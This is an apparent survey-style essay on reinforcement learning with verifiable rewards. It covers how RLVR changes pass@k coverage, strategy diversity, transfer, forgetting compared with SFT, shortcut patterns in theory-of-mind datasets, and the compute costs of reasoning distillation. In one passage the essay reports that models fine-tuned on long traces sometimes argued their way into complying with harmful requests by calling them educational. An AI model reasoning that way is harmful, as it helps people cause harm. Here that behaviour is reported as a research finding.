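Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training could take a model past what its base model can do. The developers of ProRL, a 2025 method for prolonged reinforcement learning, argue that it can. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports their view that base models keep up with RLVR-trained models only in specialised domains where the base models were already well trained, and that RLVR can substantially expand reasoning elsewhere.

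Long runs tend to stall because the model's attempts become too similar. ProRL modifies GRPO to keep them varied. For example, it periodically resets the reference copy of the model, so that the penalty for drifting from that copy does not keep the model close to its starting point.

Wu and colleagues, four of whom co-wrote ProRL, compared two ProRL models with their common starting point, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. With one attempt at each hard graph-colouring puzzle, the first ProRL model solved 96% and the starting model solved 12%. With 2,048 attempts, both solved all of them. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tested. These included BoxNet, where the solver plans how to move coloured boxes to their targets.

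Across all 3,404 questions, however, the second ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never solved, and failed 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, where ProRL's developers expect them, but so were 113 of the losses. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, which may have left less for RLVR to add.

Artificial tasks allow a cleaner test because the researcher controls what the model has practised. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, and represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve puzzles with more numbers than those it had trained on and use tree shapes absent from its training. It had combined familiar calculations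 in new ways, which a count of solved problems would not show.

A model may first need examples of such combinations. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model had to solve a chain of algebra problems and carry each result forward. If fine-tuning had included chains of two parts, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part alone. Similarly, in *OMEGA* (2025), accuracy after reinforcement learning stayed near zero on most math problems that needed a new strategy. But *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes sudden learning after a long period without progress on some families of programming problems, so a lack of early progress does not always mean that the model will never learn.

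### Why coverage usually falls

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model whose coverage falls may still have learned something new. If a model solves a problem once in eight rollouts, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 is already close to 100%. Further training on that problem can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256. It can also make the model's methods less varied, which lowers coverage on other problems.

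Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 passes through about 7,500 mathematics problems. Over the last 15 passes, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, a measure of coverage, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, mostly early in training, but a larger number stopped being solvable as training went on. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) similarly reports that a model trained with standard GRPO could no longer solve 6.3% of the problems that the base model could solve, and newly solved 5.4%.

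When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight rollouts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Standard GRPO skips such problems. Their method gives every wrong answer a negative score, which makes it less likely and leaves more probability for answers the model has not yet produced. A refined version matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks, but its pass@1 on OlympiadBench was lower than GRPO's, at 37.1% compared with 39.6%.

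### How one mechanism can produce both results

Wu and colleagues point out that a language model normally gives every possible text some probability above zero. Strictly speaking, then, training cannot turn an impossible answer into a possible one. A new ability can only mean one that was previously too rare to find in practice, and researchers disagree partly because they differ on how rare that is.

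In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported gains and losses of coverage in the same models. They drew 1,024 answers per problem from Qwen and Gemma before and after the training runs described in the previous section. Pass@1024 fell in 11 of the 18 comparisons. These are the results for Qwen after training on mathematics alone:

| Test | Pass@1 | Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
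| AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| CodeContests | 19.7% → 25.8% | 63.1% → 63.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.7% → 46.0% | 100.0% → 97.5% |
| BoxNet | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |

The changes on AIME rest on so few correct answers that they could easily be due to chance. After training, Qwen no longer solved two questions on the 2024 exam. The base model had solved one of them three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. On the 2025 exam, the trained model solved two questions that the base model had not, one of them only once.

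The BoxNet gains are more convincing. Coverage rose further, to 67.0%, when the training included programming. Gemma's coverage rose from 16% to 30%, even though its pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. On one puzzle, Gemma got no correct answers in 1,024 attempts before training and 749 after. Its original success rate was probably below 0.29%, so training on mathematics made success on this planning puzzle at least 250 times as likely, which is in practice a new ability.

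The losses from training can be just as large as the gains. Qwen's base model solved one programming problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After training on mathematics and code, the model failed every attempt because all the programs it wrote were too slow.

Cheng and colleagues also took 16 answers per model to each of 240 questions and had another language model group them by strategy. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training on mathematics. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear among the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

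The strategies in that 12.7% may not have been new to the base model. If the base model uses a strategy 5% of the time, 16 answers will miss it 44% of the time. A second batch of 16 answers from the base model would also contain some strategies missing from the first, so the useful figure would be how far the 12.7% exceeds that share. In one of the paper's examples, 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, a standard way of finding an item in a sorted list, and none of the base model's did. But the base model could already use binary search, since it did so in half its answers to another programming question.

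The researchers propose that RLVR mainly changes how often a model selects each strategy. In an idealised version of their theory, training keeps only the strategies that work best on the training problems and preserves their relative frequencies. Suppose a model uses three strategies with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. If training keeps the last two, their probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1. The success rate then rises from 1% to 10% on a problem that only the third strategy solves, and falls from 90% to zero on a problem that only the first solves. Coverage can therefore rise or fall without the model learning any new strategy.

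The theory assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it shows that reweighting them is enough to produce both results, but it can't rule out that real models also learn new strategies.

### Rare moves in chess

Chess makes rare choices easier to observe because each position has a limited number of legal moves. Shen and colleagues estimated the probability of every legal move before and after RLVR, averaging over 128 reasoning traces per puzzle. On easy puzzles, RLVR mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. But it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred, which helps explain why pass@16 improved so little.

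Shen and colleagues found that a single rule for converting the model's probabilities before RLVR into those after it fitted only moderately well, and that the effect of training varied a great deal from one position to another. If RLVR only sharpened the model's existing preferences, one such rule would work at every position.

A model that gives a move a 4% probability can already find it, about once in 25 attempts. But a puzzle usually requires several correct moves in a row. If a solution takes three moves and each has a 4% chance, the model will find the whole line about once in 15,600 attempts. If each chance rises to 50%, it will solve the puzzle once in eight. Modest changes to individual choices can therefore add up to what looks like a new ability. The chess models still had limits. After RLVR, their traces considered more alternatives but did not look further ahead, and the models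 still struggled with lines of more than five moves.

### Agents that search for information

Agents also have to make a series of choices, and Yue and colleagues suggested that interaction over many turns might let RLVR-trained models do things the base model cannot. Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (April 2026), using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that could search a small set of documents. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, and sampling more answers cannot replace the second search. For instance, to find the nationality of a film's director, the agent must first find out who the director is.

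On 100 such questions, the base model solved 77 at least once in 64 attempts, and the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 81, including five that the base model missed. It failed on one that the base model had solved. A model fine-tuned on worked examples for the same 200 training problems solved only 73. But with one attempt per question, the reinforcement learning model scored 33.5%, slightly below the base model's 36.3%. Usually the opposite happens, with single-attempt accuracy rising and the number of questions solved at least once in many attempts falling.

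Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do, but the numbers are too small to settle the question. If training had no effect, a split at least as uneven as the observed five to one would still occur about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the same model gained three and lost three. A model that fails 64 times in a row could also still have a success rate of more than 4%. The contrast with fine-tuning is stronger, since the reinforcement learning model solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model missed, and missed only one that the fine-tuned model solved.

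The researchers attribute this gain to reweighting too. Neither the base model nor the reinforcement learning model benefited from more than two searches, so the training had not taught the agent to search for longer. The base model could predict the trained agent's search terms fairly well but its reasoning about the results less well, which suggests that much of the change was in how the agent used what it found.

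### Does coverage matter to a user who sees one answer?

Pass@1 is the relevant measure for someone who asks a question once and reads one answer. In the two-problem example, that user should prefer the trained model. Its inability to solve the second problem hardly matters to them, because the base model would have solved it only once in a hundred attempts. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to study the limits of a model's reasoning, not to measure its practical usefulness.

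Coverage at 1,000 attempts can also overstate a model's ability. Each GPQA Diamond question has four answer choices, so 16 random guesses would include the right one 99% of the time. The base model's perfect pass@1024 on that benchmark is therefore very little evidence of ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Models do not guess at random, but a single correct answer in 1,024 is weak evidence of ability unless someone checks the working.

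In tests by Cheng and colleagues, Qwen's base model solved about as many problems in four attempts as the mathematics-trained model did in one. The gap was at most 1.3 points on MATH500, both AIME exams and BoxNet. With a perfect checker to pick out the correct answer, RLVR therefore improved results on these tests about as much as three extra attempts per problem would.

Coverage matters to developers even when it doesn't matter to users, because a model that no longer produces rare correct answers has less to learn from in the next round of RLVR.

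### What the mathematical results of 2026 add

In 2026 AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics. Nobody had found these proofs before, so the systems cannot have copied them from their training data. But a new proof can still consist of steps that the model could perform before RLVR. Outsiders cannot test whether these proofs do, because they have no version of these systems without RLVR.

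The results make it harder to treat the base model as a permanent limit in practice. Yue and colleagues made their claim about RLVR as it was done in early 2025, mostly on small open models, and suggested that longer training and multi-turn interaction might overcome the limit. Commercial developers have since adopted both.

Long proofs also make it hard to distinguish greater reliability from new ability. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps and a single error ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. At 99% per step, it would succeed about once in seven. Training that only made each step more reliable would therefore let the model complete a proof that the base model could not complete in any practical number of full attempts. Retrying with the base model becomes practical if a proof checker can test each step as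 the model writes it. The model could then retry only the steps that failed, and would need about 222 single-step attempts to finish the proof.

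## What decides whether a gain carries over?

If training mostly changes how often a model uses methods it already has, performance should improve on other tasks that the favored methods solve and fall on tasks that need different ones. Researchers have also proposed that transfer depends on whether the model learns from its own attempts, what the reward measures, and whether a trick can solve the training problems.

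### Shared strategies

The theory that Cheng and colleagues used to explain changes in coverage also applies to transfer. In this theory, a model picks a strategy and then carries it out, and training shifts its choice of strategy. How much this shift carries over to a new task depends on how much the model's internal representation of that task overlaps with its representation of each training problem.

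To find out which strategies survive on the new task, take each strategy and add up the overlaps of the training problems it solves. The strategies with the highest total form a set $S$. After long training, with a very small penalty for drifting from the reference copy, the model uses only the strategies in $S$, in their original proportions. If $M$ is the set of strategies that work on the new task and $\pi_0$ gives the base model's probabilities, the chance of picking a working strategy becomes

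$$\frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

Suppose the base model picks strategies A, B and C on a new task with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training has favoured A and B. The trained model stops using C, so the probabilities of A and B rise to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.3/0.8 = 0.375.

| What works on the new task | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Only B | 0.3 | 0.375 |
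| Only C | 0.2 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.5 | 0.375 |

In the last row, performance falls even though training favoured one of the two strategies that work.

Shorter training has a milder effect. If it multiplies the odds of A and B against C by 100 on a single training problem, and the overlap with the new task is 0.5, the odds on the new task rise by a factor of $100^{0.5}$, or 10. The model then picks C about 2.4% of the time instead of never. With zero overlap, the odds on the new task don't change.

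For simplicity, the theory assumes that the model's representations of problems stay frozen during training and that the training problems are unrelated, or at least mathematically independent. For the 48,000 problems in Cheng and colleagues' own experiment, independence would require a representation with at least 48,000 dimensions. To predict a test score from the choice of strategy, the theory also assumes that training does not change how well the model carries out a strategy on the new task. The theory does not cover a model that learns to make fewer algebra mistakes or to recognise that an unfamiliar problem resembles a familiar one.

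A study by Cheng and colleagues provides direct evidence that training changes which strategies a model chooses outside the domain it was trained on. After training on mathematics alone, Qwen used fewer distinct strategies per question on all six benchmarks, including three outside mathematics. The largest declines were in programming. On the programming question where the base model had used binary search in half its answers, the trained model used it in all 16 of its answers.

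It is less certain whether these shifts explain the gains and losses in test scores. Cheng and colleagues did not measure the overlaps or predict in advance which tasks would improve, and they say only that their scores are compatible with the theory. The theory also does not obviously explain why two teams found opposite effects on following instructions after training the same base model on nearly the same problems.

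### The model's own attempts or a teacher's

In the same theory, RLVR favours every strategy that works on the training problems, while imitation favours only the strategies the teacher demonstrated. If the teacher always used A, imitation would remove both B and C, and success on a task that needs B would fall from 0.3 to zero instead of rising to 0.375 as it would under RLVR.

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that made this contrast well known. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game and a navigation task, then tested it under changed rules. In the card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to give relative ones, such as "left".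 Each task had a text version and a version with images.

| Task under the new rule | Before | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, but only by about three points in the card game. The model also needed a round of SFT first to produce answers in a stable format, so the experiment does not show that reinforcement learning works well by itself.

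The collapse in navigation looks more like a habit than a lost skill, since a model that kept answering "north" when the rules called for "left" would score close to zero even if it could still navigate. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) supports this reading, attributing much of the failure to training on a single fixed set of instructions. Varying the instructions during SFT let models follow new ones, and adding worked reasoning helped them with harder versions of the tasks, such as making the target from five cards. With both changes, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's benchmarks.

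#### Staying close to the base model

The case for RLVR is stronger on forgetting than on transfer. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either GRPO or SFT. They trained dozens of versions with different settings so that they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. As the new skill improved, scores on six unrelated benchmarks barely moved with GRPO but fell substantially with SFT, most sharply in the mathematics experiment.

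Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far each method moves the model from its starting point. They measure the distance on the new task with the KL divergence:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are the probabilities that the base model and the trained model assign to answer $y$. The distance is large when the trained model has nearly stopped giving answers that the base model often gave.

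Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, X and Y, and a wrong one, Z, and the base model gives them with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. RLVR rewards X and Y equally. If it raises their probabilities in proportion until the model is right 99% of the time, the three probabilities become 0.849, 0.141 and 0.01, and the KL divergence from the base model is 0.78. Training on the answers of a teacher that always writes Y might instead change them to 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. That model would also be right 99% of the time, but its KL divergence would be 3.25.

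A curve based on this distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment, whichever method had trained the network, and 71% in the language models. The size of the change in the network's parameters predicted forgetting much less well. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) similarly reports that, after fine-tuning on school mathematics, scores for helpfulness and safety fell as the KL divergence grew, though they fell less in larger models.

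Shenfeld and colleagues used the chemistry questions to test whether RLVR's advantage comes from learning from the model's own attempts or from learning from wrong answers. Training only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while training on another model's right and wrong answers behaved like SFT. The advantage therefore came from learning from the model's own attempts.

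Imitation therefore need not cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the image experiment, the researchers worked out which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting point, and SFT on those labels forgot less than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network already trained by reinforcement learning did as well as reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that, in a simplified simulation, SFT could also forget less than reinforcement learning if the starting model had a single preferred kind of answer, though the paper considers several preferred kinds more realistic for a language model.

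Two theoretical results conflict on what happens when training has no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning ends at the fully successful model closest to the starting one, which would keep A and B in their original ratio of 5 to 3. According to Cheng and colleagues' theory, the model ends up using only the successful strategies that were most probable at the start, so B would disappear along with C. The conflict matters for transfer to any task that needs B, and neither team's experiments resolve it.

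Staying close to the base model partly protects what the model could already do, though RLVR-trained Qwen still got worse on instructions and safety. This closeness cannot explain why scores rise on new tasks. There is good evidence that RLVR causes less forgetting in small and medium-sized models, but Shenfeld and colleagues say that its effect on the largest models is unknown. They also cannot yet explain why a larger shift on one task damages performance on others.

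#### When imitation carries over

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the main exception in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long traces from Qwen3-32B. Cheng and colleagues had used the same student and teacher models, so the two sets of results are easy to compare.

| Test | Cheng and colleagues: before → after SFT | Ren and colleagues: before → after SFT |
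|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 → 63.0 | 14.7 → 66.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 → 18.8 | 37.5 → 55.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.4 → 56.1 | 44.1 → 63.3 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 66.2 → 22.0 | 64.2 → 68.9 |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up facts) | 35.8 → 0.0 | 54.7 → 72.8 |

The two models gained almost equally in mathematics, but Cheng and colleagues' model forgot a great deal, while Ren and colleagues' model improved in every area. The most important difference seems to be the length of training. Ren and colleagues went through their examples eight times, and Cheng and colleagues one and a half times. When Ren and colleagues stopped after one pass, their gains also carried over little to programming and science, and their model became worse at following instructions. With further training, scores outside mathematics typically dipped, recovered and then passed the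 base model's. The model's answers first became very long, with much unproductive exploration, and then shortened as accuracy improved.

Repeating examples helped more than adding new ones. With the number and size of the updates fixed, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA Diamond, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8%. Too much training did damage, mainly when the researchers also kept the learning rate high throughout. Differences in grading may explain part of the contrast in the table, since the two teams' scores for the untrained model differ by 19 points on HaluEval. Even so, the severe forgetting in the earlier distillation experiments probably came partly from stopping training too soon.

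The content of the examples mattered as well. Low-quality solutions lowered the LiveCodeBench score from 37.5% to 20.4%. Long traces from Countdown, the number game, raised it to 43.8% and raised GPQA Diamond from 44.1% to 53.0%. This is some of the best evidence for shared strategies, because Countdown involves neither programming nor science and has little in common with those tests except habits such as checking and backtracking. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* that the choice of teacher also matters. Students fit traces from DeepSeek-R1 more easily than traces from gpt-oss-120b, but the DeepSeek-R1 traces led to worse results on reasoning benchmarks. Results improved when the traces that changed direction most often were removed.

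Only capable student models benefited much, as weaker ones copied the length of the traces without gaining much. Training on long traces also made models less safe. They sometimes reasoned their way into complying with harmful requests, for example by concluding that the purpose was educational. Removing the traces from the training data made this loss of safety much smaller. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still treats the dispute over memorisation as open, but the simple rule that imitation memorises and reinforcement learning generalises now looks wrong.

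### The reward and the prompts

Comparisons of RLVR with training on human preferences usually change both the domain of the prompts and the source of the reward, with a reward model replacing the automatic check. *Where and What to Reward?* separates these changes by training Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning on 5,000 prompts, using the same algorithm and number of steps each time. The prompts are competition mathematics, questions with known answers from many academic fields, or open-ended chat requests. The reward comes either from a check against the known answer or from a reward model that scores the whole response without access to that answer. Chat requests have no known answer, so they can only be paired with the reward model.

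| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Many fields, answer check | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Many fields, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

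Gains carried over between chat and mathematics in both directions, but unequally. Training on chat improved MATH500 scores almost as much as training on mathematics did, even though only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics. Training with an answer check kept a small lead only on the AIME. Every run also improved conversation, but the gains were much larger when a reward model scored responses to open-ended prompts. The runs kept the same order when a second model judged the conversations, although the chat-trained model's lead over the two models trained with answer checks shrank from 26–31 points to 10–13.

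It is doubtful how much of this is a transfer of reasoning, because the starting model had not learned to answer requests. On a second conversation test, about a quarter of its responses ran until they hit the length limit, compared with 3.2% after training on mathematics. Any of the training runs could teach a model to finish its answer. Formatting also had a large effect on the programming tests. Correcting the untrained 8-billion-parameter version's line breaks raised one programming score from 9.8% to 43.1%. The gain on MATH500 is harder to explain in these ways, since an error analysis found that reasoning mistakes fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, while formatting errors were rare throughout.

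In a repeat with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already followed instructions, none of the four training runs changed the model's HumanEval score by as much as two points. Training with an answer check raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8% to about 23%, while training on chat prompts with the reward model raised it to 35.1%. Much of the transfer to programming and conversation therefore seems to depend on starting from a raw pretrained model.

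The experiment gives good evidence that, to improve qualities an answer check ignores, developers need a reward that measures those qualities and prompts whose answers can differ in them. It cannot show whether long reasoning traces would transfer differently, because the models trained without a thinking mode and with responses limited to 3,072 tokens.

### Shortcuts in the training data

A model trained with a correct reward can still learn the wrong lesson if the right answers follow a pattern unrelated to the intended skill. Two theory-of-mind studies that both trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct seem to show the difference this makes.

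In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) used RLVR to train seven models, one on each possible combination of three collections of stories and conversations (Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM). Scores on the trained tasks rose steeply, in one case from 27% to 91.5% on FANToM's yes-or-no questions. But that model did no better than before at listing the characters who knew a fact in the same conversations. On OpenToM, which was not used in training, the seven models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, while the untrained model scored 59.2% when told to think step by step.

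The results on Hi-ToM suggest the cause. A first-order question in Hi-ToM is about what Anna thinks, a second-order question is about what Anna thinks Ben thinks, and so on. The untrained model did worse on higher orders, scoring 65.8% on the first and 34.2% on the fourth. After training on only the first three orders, it scored 73.3% on the first and 94.2% on the fourth. Sarangi and Salam concluded that the model had learned a pattern in how the stories were generated.

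Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, identified such a pattern. In Hi-ToM, the answer is nearly always the place where the object was when the first person named in the question left the scene. This rule alone gets 99% of third- and fourth-order questions right. To find others, the researchers asked a language model to suggest simple rules for each of eight collections and flagged any collection on which a rule beat guessing by at least 20 points. They also looked for telltale wording. Four collections failed, including all three that Sarangi and Salam had used for training. (FANToM and Hi-ToM also supplied some of the mixed results on theory of mind in the robustness tests.)

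Zhong and colleagues then trained on the four clean collections. On OpenToM, RLVR with reasoning reached 89.1% and SFT 83.1%. The two methods tied on first-order questions, and RLVR led by about ten points on second-order ones. RLVR without written reasoning reached only 78.7%. When the researchers changed a few words in each story, such as "like" to "dislike", so that the right answer flipped, the RLVR model lost 8 points and the SFT model lost 17.

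These figures come from models tested on the same collection they trained on, so they are not measures of transfer. Some of the other tests come closer. A model trained only on first-order questions from OpenToM scored 74.3% on second-order ones, compared with 65.3% after SFT and 45.7% before training. Moving to a different collection brought smaller gains, and there the two studies look much more alike:

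| | Sarangi and Salam | Zhong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Hi-ToM, FANToM, ExploreToM | OpenToM |
| Shortcuts in the training data | Yes | None found |
| Clean test from another collection | OpenToM | ToMATO |
| Before training | 59.2% | 67.5% |
| After RLVR | 56.9–61.8% | 70.4% |

The best of Sarangi and Salam's seven models gained 2.6 points and Zhong and colleagues' model gained 2.9. The later study also reports a nine-point gain on ExploreToM, but its own audit had flagged that collection, so a high score there may not require theory of mind. The choice of baseline also matters, because telling Sarangi and Salam's untrained model to think step by step raised its OpenToM score by 3.9 points, more than either gain from training.

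An experiment in the second study provides better evidence that shortcuts do harm. When Zhong and colleagues trained the same model on ExploreToM, its score on Hi-ToM fell from 43.6% to 35.3% with RLVR and to 34.2% with SFT. Because the score fell with both methods, the learning method is unlikely to be the cause. But the clean and flawed training sets also differed in their stories and question types, and the researchers tested transfer from each on different test collections. Shortcuts clearly inflate scores on the training task, but the evidence that removing them produces broad transfer is weak.

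### An experiment that could separate the conditions

The studies above usually changed several conditions at once. A cleaner experiment would start with artificial problems, like those in Countdown, where the researchers know every strategy that works. Before training, they would record how often the base model uses each strategy. They would also teach it the answer format, so that learning the format would not be mistaken for transfer.

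They would then make two training sets, identical except for a shortcut planted in one, and train the model on each set in four ways: RLVR with an answer check, RLVR with a reward model, imitation of the model's own correct attempts, and imitation of a teacher that always used the same strategy. Some of the new tasks would need strategies that the training favoured, others would need strategies it did not, and the rest would be open-ended requests. The shortcut would not work on any of them.

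If shared strategies determine whether a gain carries over, scores should rise on tasks that need the favoured strategies and fall on those that need others, by amounts the researchers could calculate before training. If forgetting depends on distance from the base model, it should track the KL divergence regardless of the training method, and training the model to imitate its own attempts should cause about as little forgetting as RLVR. A planted shortcut should wipe out the gains under all four methods. The choice of reward should matter mainly for the open-ended requests.

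With three repeats on each of two base models, the design needs 48 runs. The 4-billion-parameter runs in *Where and What to Reward?* took 20 to 27 GPU-hours each. At that rate, the experiment would take roughly 1,000 to 1,300 GPU-hours, about 1% of what DeepSeek-AI used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

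## Can the same gains be had more cheaply?

If RLVR mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, as one side of the dispute over coverage holds, a cheaper method might produce the same gains. A developer could fine-tune a larger model on ordinary answers, train a small add-on with a few dozen problems, sample more carefully from the base model, or have an existing reasoning model correct a student model's attempts. Some of these methods avoid the cost of reasoning-oriented training, while others rely on a teacher model that someone else has already paid to train.

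### One teacher, two kinds of answer

Reasoning distillation takes far less compute than a large reinforcement learning run, but its long traces mean it takes much more than ordinary fine-tuning. A developer could use that extra compute to train a larger student model instead. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) compared these two uses of compute. They gave the same prompts to Qwen3-235B-A22B twice, once with thinking mode on and once with it off, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on one set of answers or the other. Because the prompts and teacher were the same, the two sets differed mainly in whether they included reasoning traces.

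They tested the students on 18 benchmarks, half of them multiple-choice and half open-ended. These are the average scores on the 12 general and mathematical benchmarks after training on 1.3 million general-purpose prompts. Each cell gives the ordinary student's score first and the reasoning student's second.

| Student size | General, open-ended | General, multiple-choice | Maths, open-ended | Maths, multiple-choice |
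|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24.9 / 41.3 | 49.6 / 43.5 | 17.7 / 22.4 | 28.6 / 29.9 |
| 1.5B | 37.0 / 60.5 | 65.2 / 65.0 | 24.1 / 43.7 | 41.2 / 56.1 |
| 3B | 52.2 / 64.7 | 72.0 / 75.6 | 39.9 / 55.4 | 60.3 / 70.9 |
| 7B | 56.4 / 70.4 | 79.1 / 84.2 | 45.0 / 66.3 | 63.9 / 85.7 |
| 14B | 66.1 / 74.2 | 82.3 / 90.4 | 53.6 / 74.7 | 76.2 / 90.9 |

At equal size, the reasoning student beat the ordinary one in 18 of the 20 comparisons. On open-ended mathematics, the 3B reasoning student even beat the 14B ordinary one.

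### Why the result reverses at equal compute

The reasoning traces were 5 to 20 times as long as the ordinary answers, so training a student of the same size on them took roughly 5 to 20 times as much compute. If the traces are ten times as long, training a 1.5B student on them takes about as much compute as training a 15B student on ordinary answers to the same prompts. The closest match is the 14B ordinary student, which scores 6 to 20 points higher than the 1.5B reasoning student in all four columns. If the traces are only five times as long, the 14B ordinary student should instead be compared with the 3B reasoning student, which scores slightly higher on open-ended mathematics and lower in the other three columns.

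Boizard and colleagues calculated the FLOPs for each student and plotted accuracy against compute. In most cases the ordinary students were on or near the Pareto frontier, the best accuracy available for each amount of compute. On general multiple-choice tests, for example, a 7B ordinary student needed a fifth of the training compute of a 3B reasoning student to reach similar accuracy. The reasoning students also used more compute to answer questions, because their outputs were about 7 times as long on open-ended tasks and 10 to 15 times as long on multiple-choice ones.

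The exception was open-ended tasks, where reasoning students of 7B and above reached the frontier. The paper is inconsistent about whether this applies to training compute. According to one passage, no reasoning student matched an ordinary student trained with the same compute at any size tested, but according to another, reasoning students reach both the training and the inference frontier from 7B upwards. In both passages, the gap narrows as the students grow.

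Boizard and colleagues conclude that the format of a task matters more than its subject. They checked this by comparing one open-ended and one multiple-choice test in each of law, code and physics. When summarising code, a 7B reasoning student matched an ordinary one with the same inference compute, but took 1.3 times as much compute to train. On multiple-choice questions about code, a 3B reasoning student used ten times as much inference compute as an ordinary 7B student with similar accuracy. But each subject had only one test of each format, so other differences between the tests could explain part of the contrast.

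Small student models trained to reason were especially inefficient because they got more answers wrong, and their traces for wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as those for right ones. They often explored dead ends or restated the problem. Cutting off long traces did not help, because the loss in accuracy offset the benefit of shorter traces.

The comparison leaves out the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, and including it would make reasoning look worse. The teacher has 22 billion active parameters, so it uses about 44 billion FLOPs to generate each token, while training a 3B student on that token takes about 18 billion. With traces five times as long, a 3B reasoning student takes about as much compute to train as a 14B ordinary student, but about 2.4 times as much when the teacher's compute is included for both students. The comparison also leaves out the compute used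 to pretrain the larger student, and including that would favour reasoning. A developer who downloads both the base model and the published training answers doesn't have to spend compute on either pretraining or generating answers.

### Using fewer traces

The traces did more harm when they covered only mathematics. After training on 300,000 mathematics prompts, the 0.5B reasoning student scored 8.2% on open-ended general tasks, while the ordinary student trained on the same prompts scored 31.8%. The gap shrank to 11 points at 3B and under 2 at 14B. On general multiple-choice tests, the 7B and 14B reasoning students scored 7 to 9 points higher than the ordinary ones.

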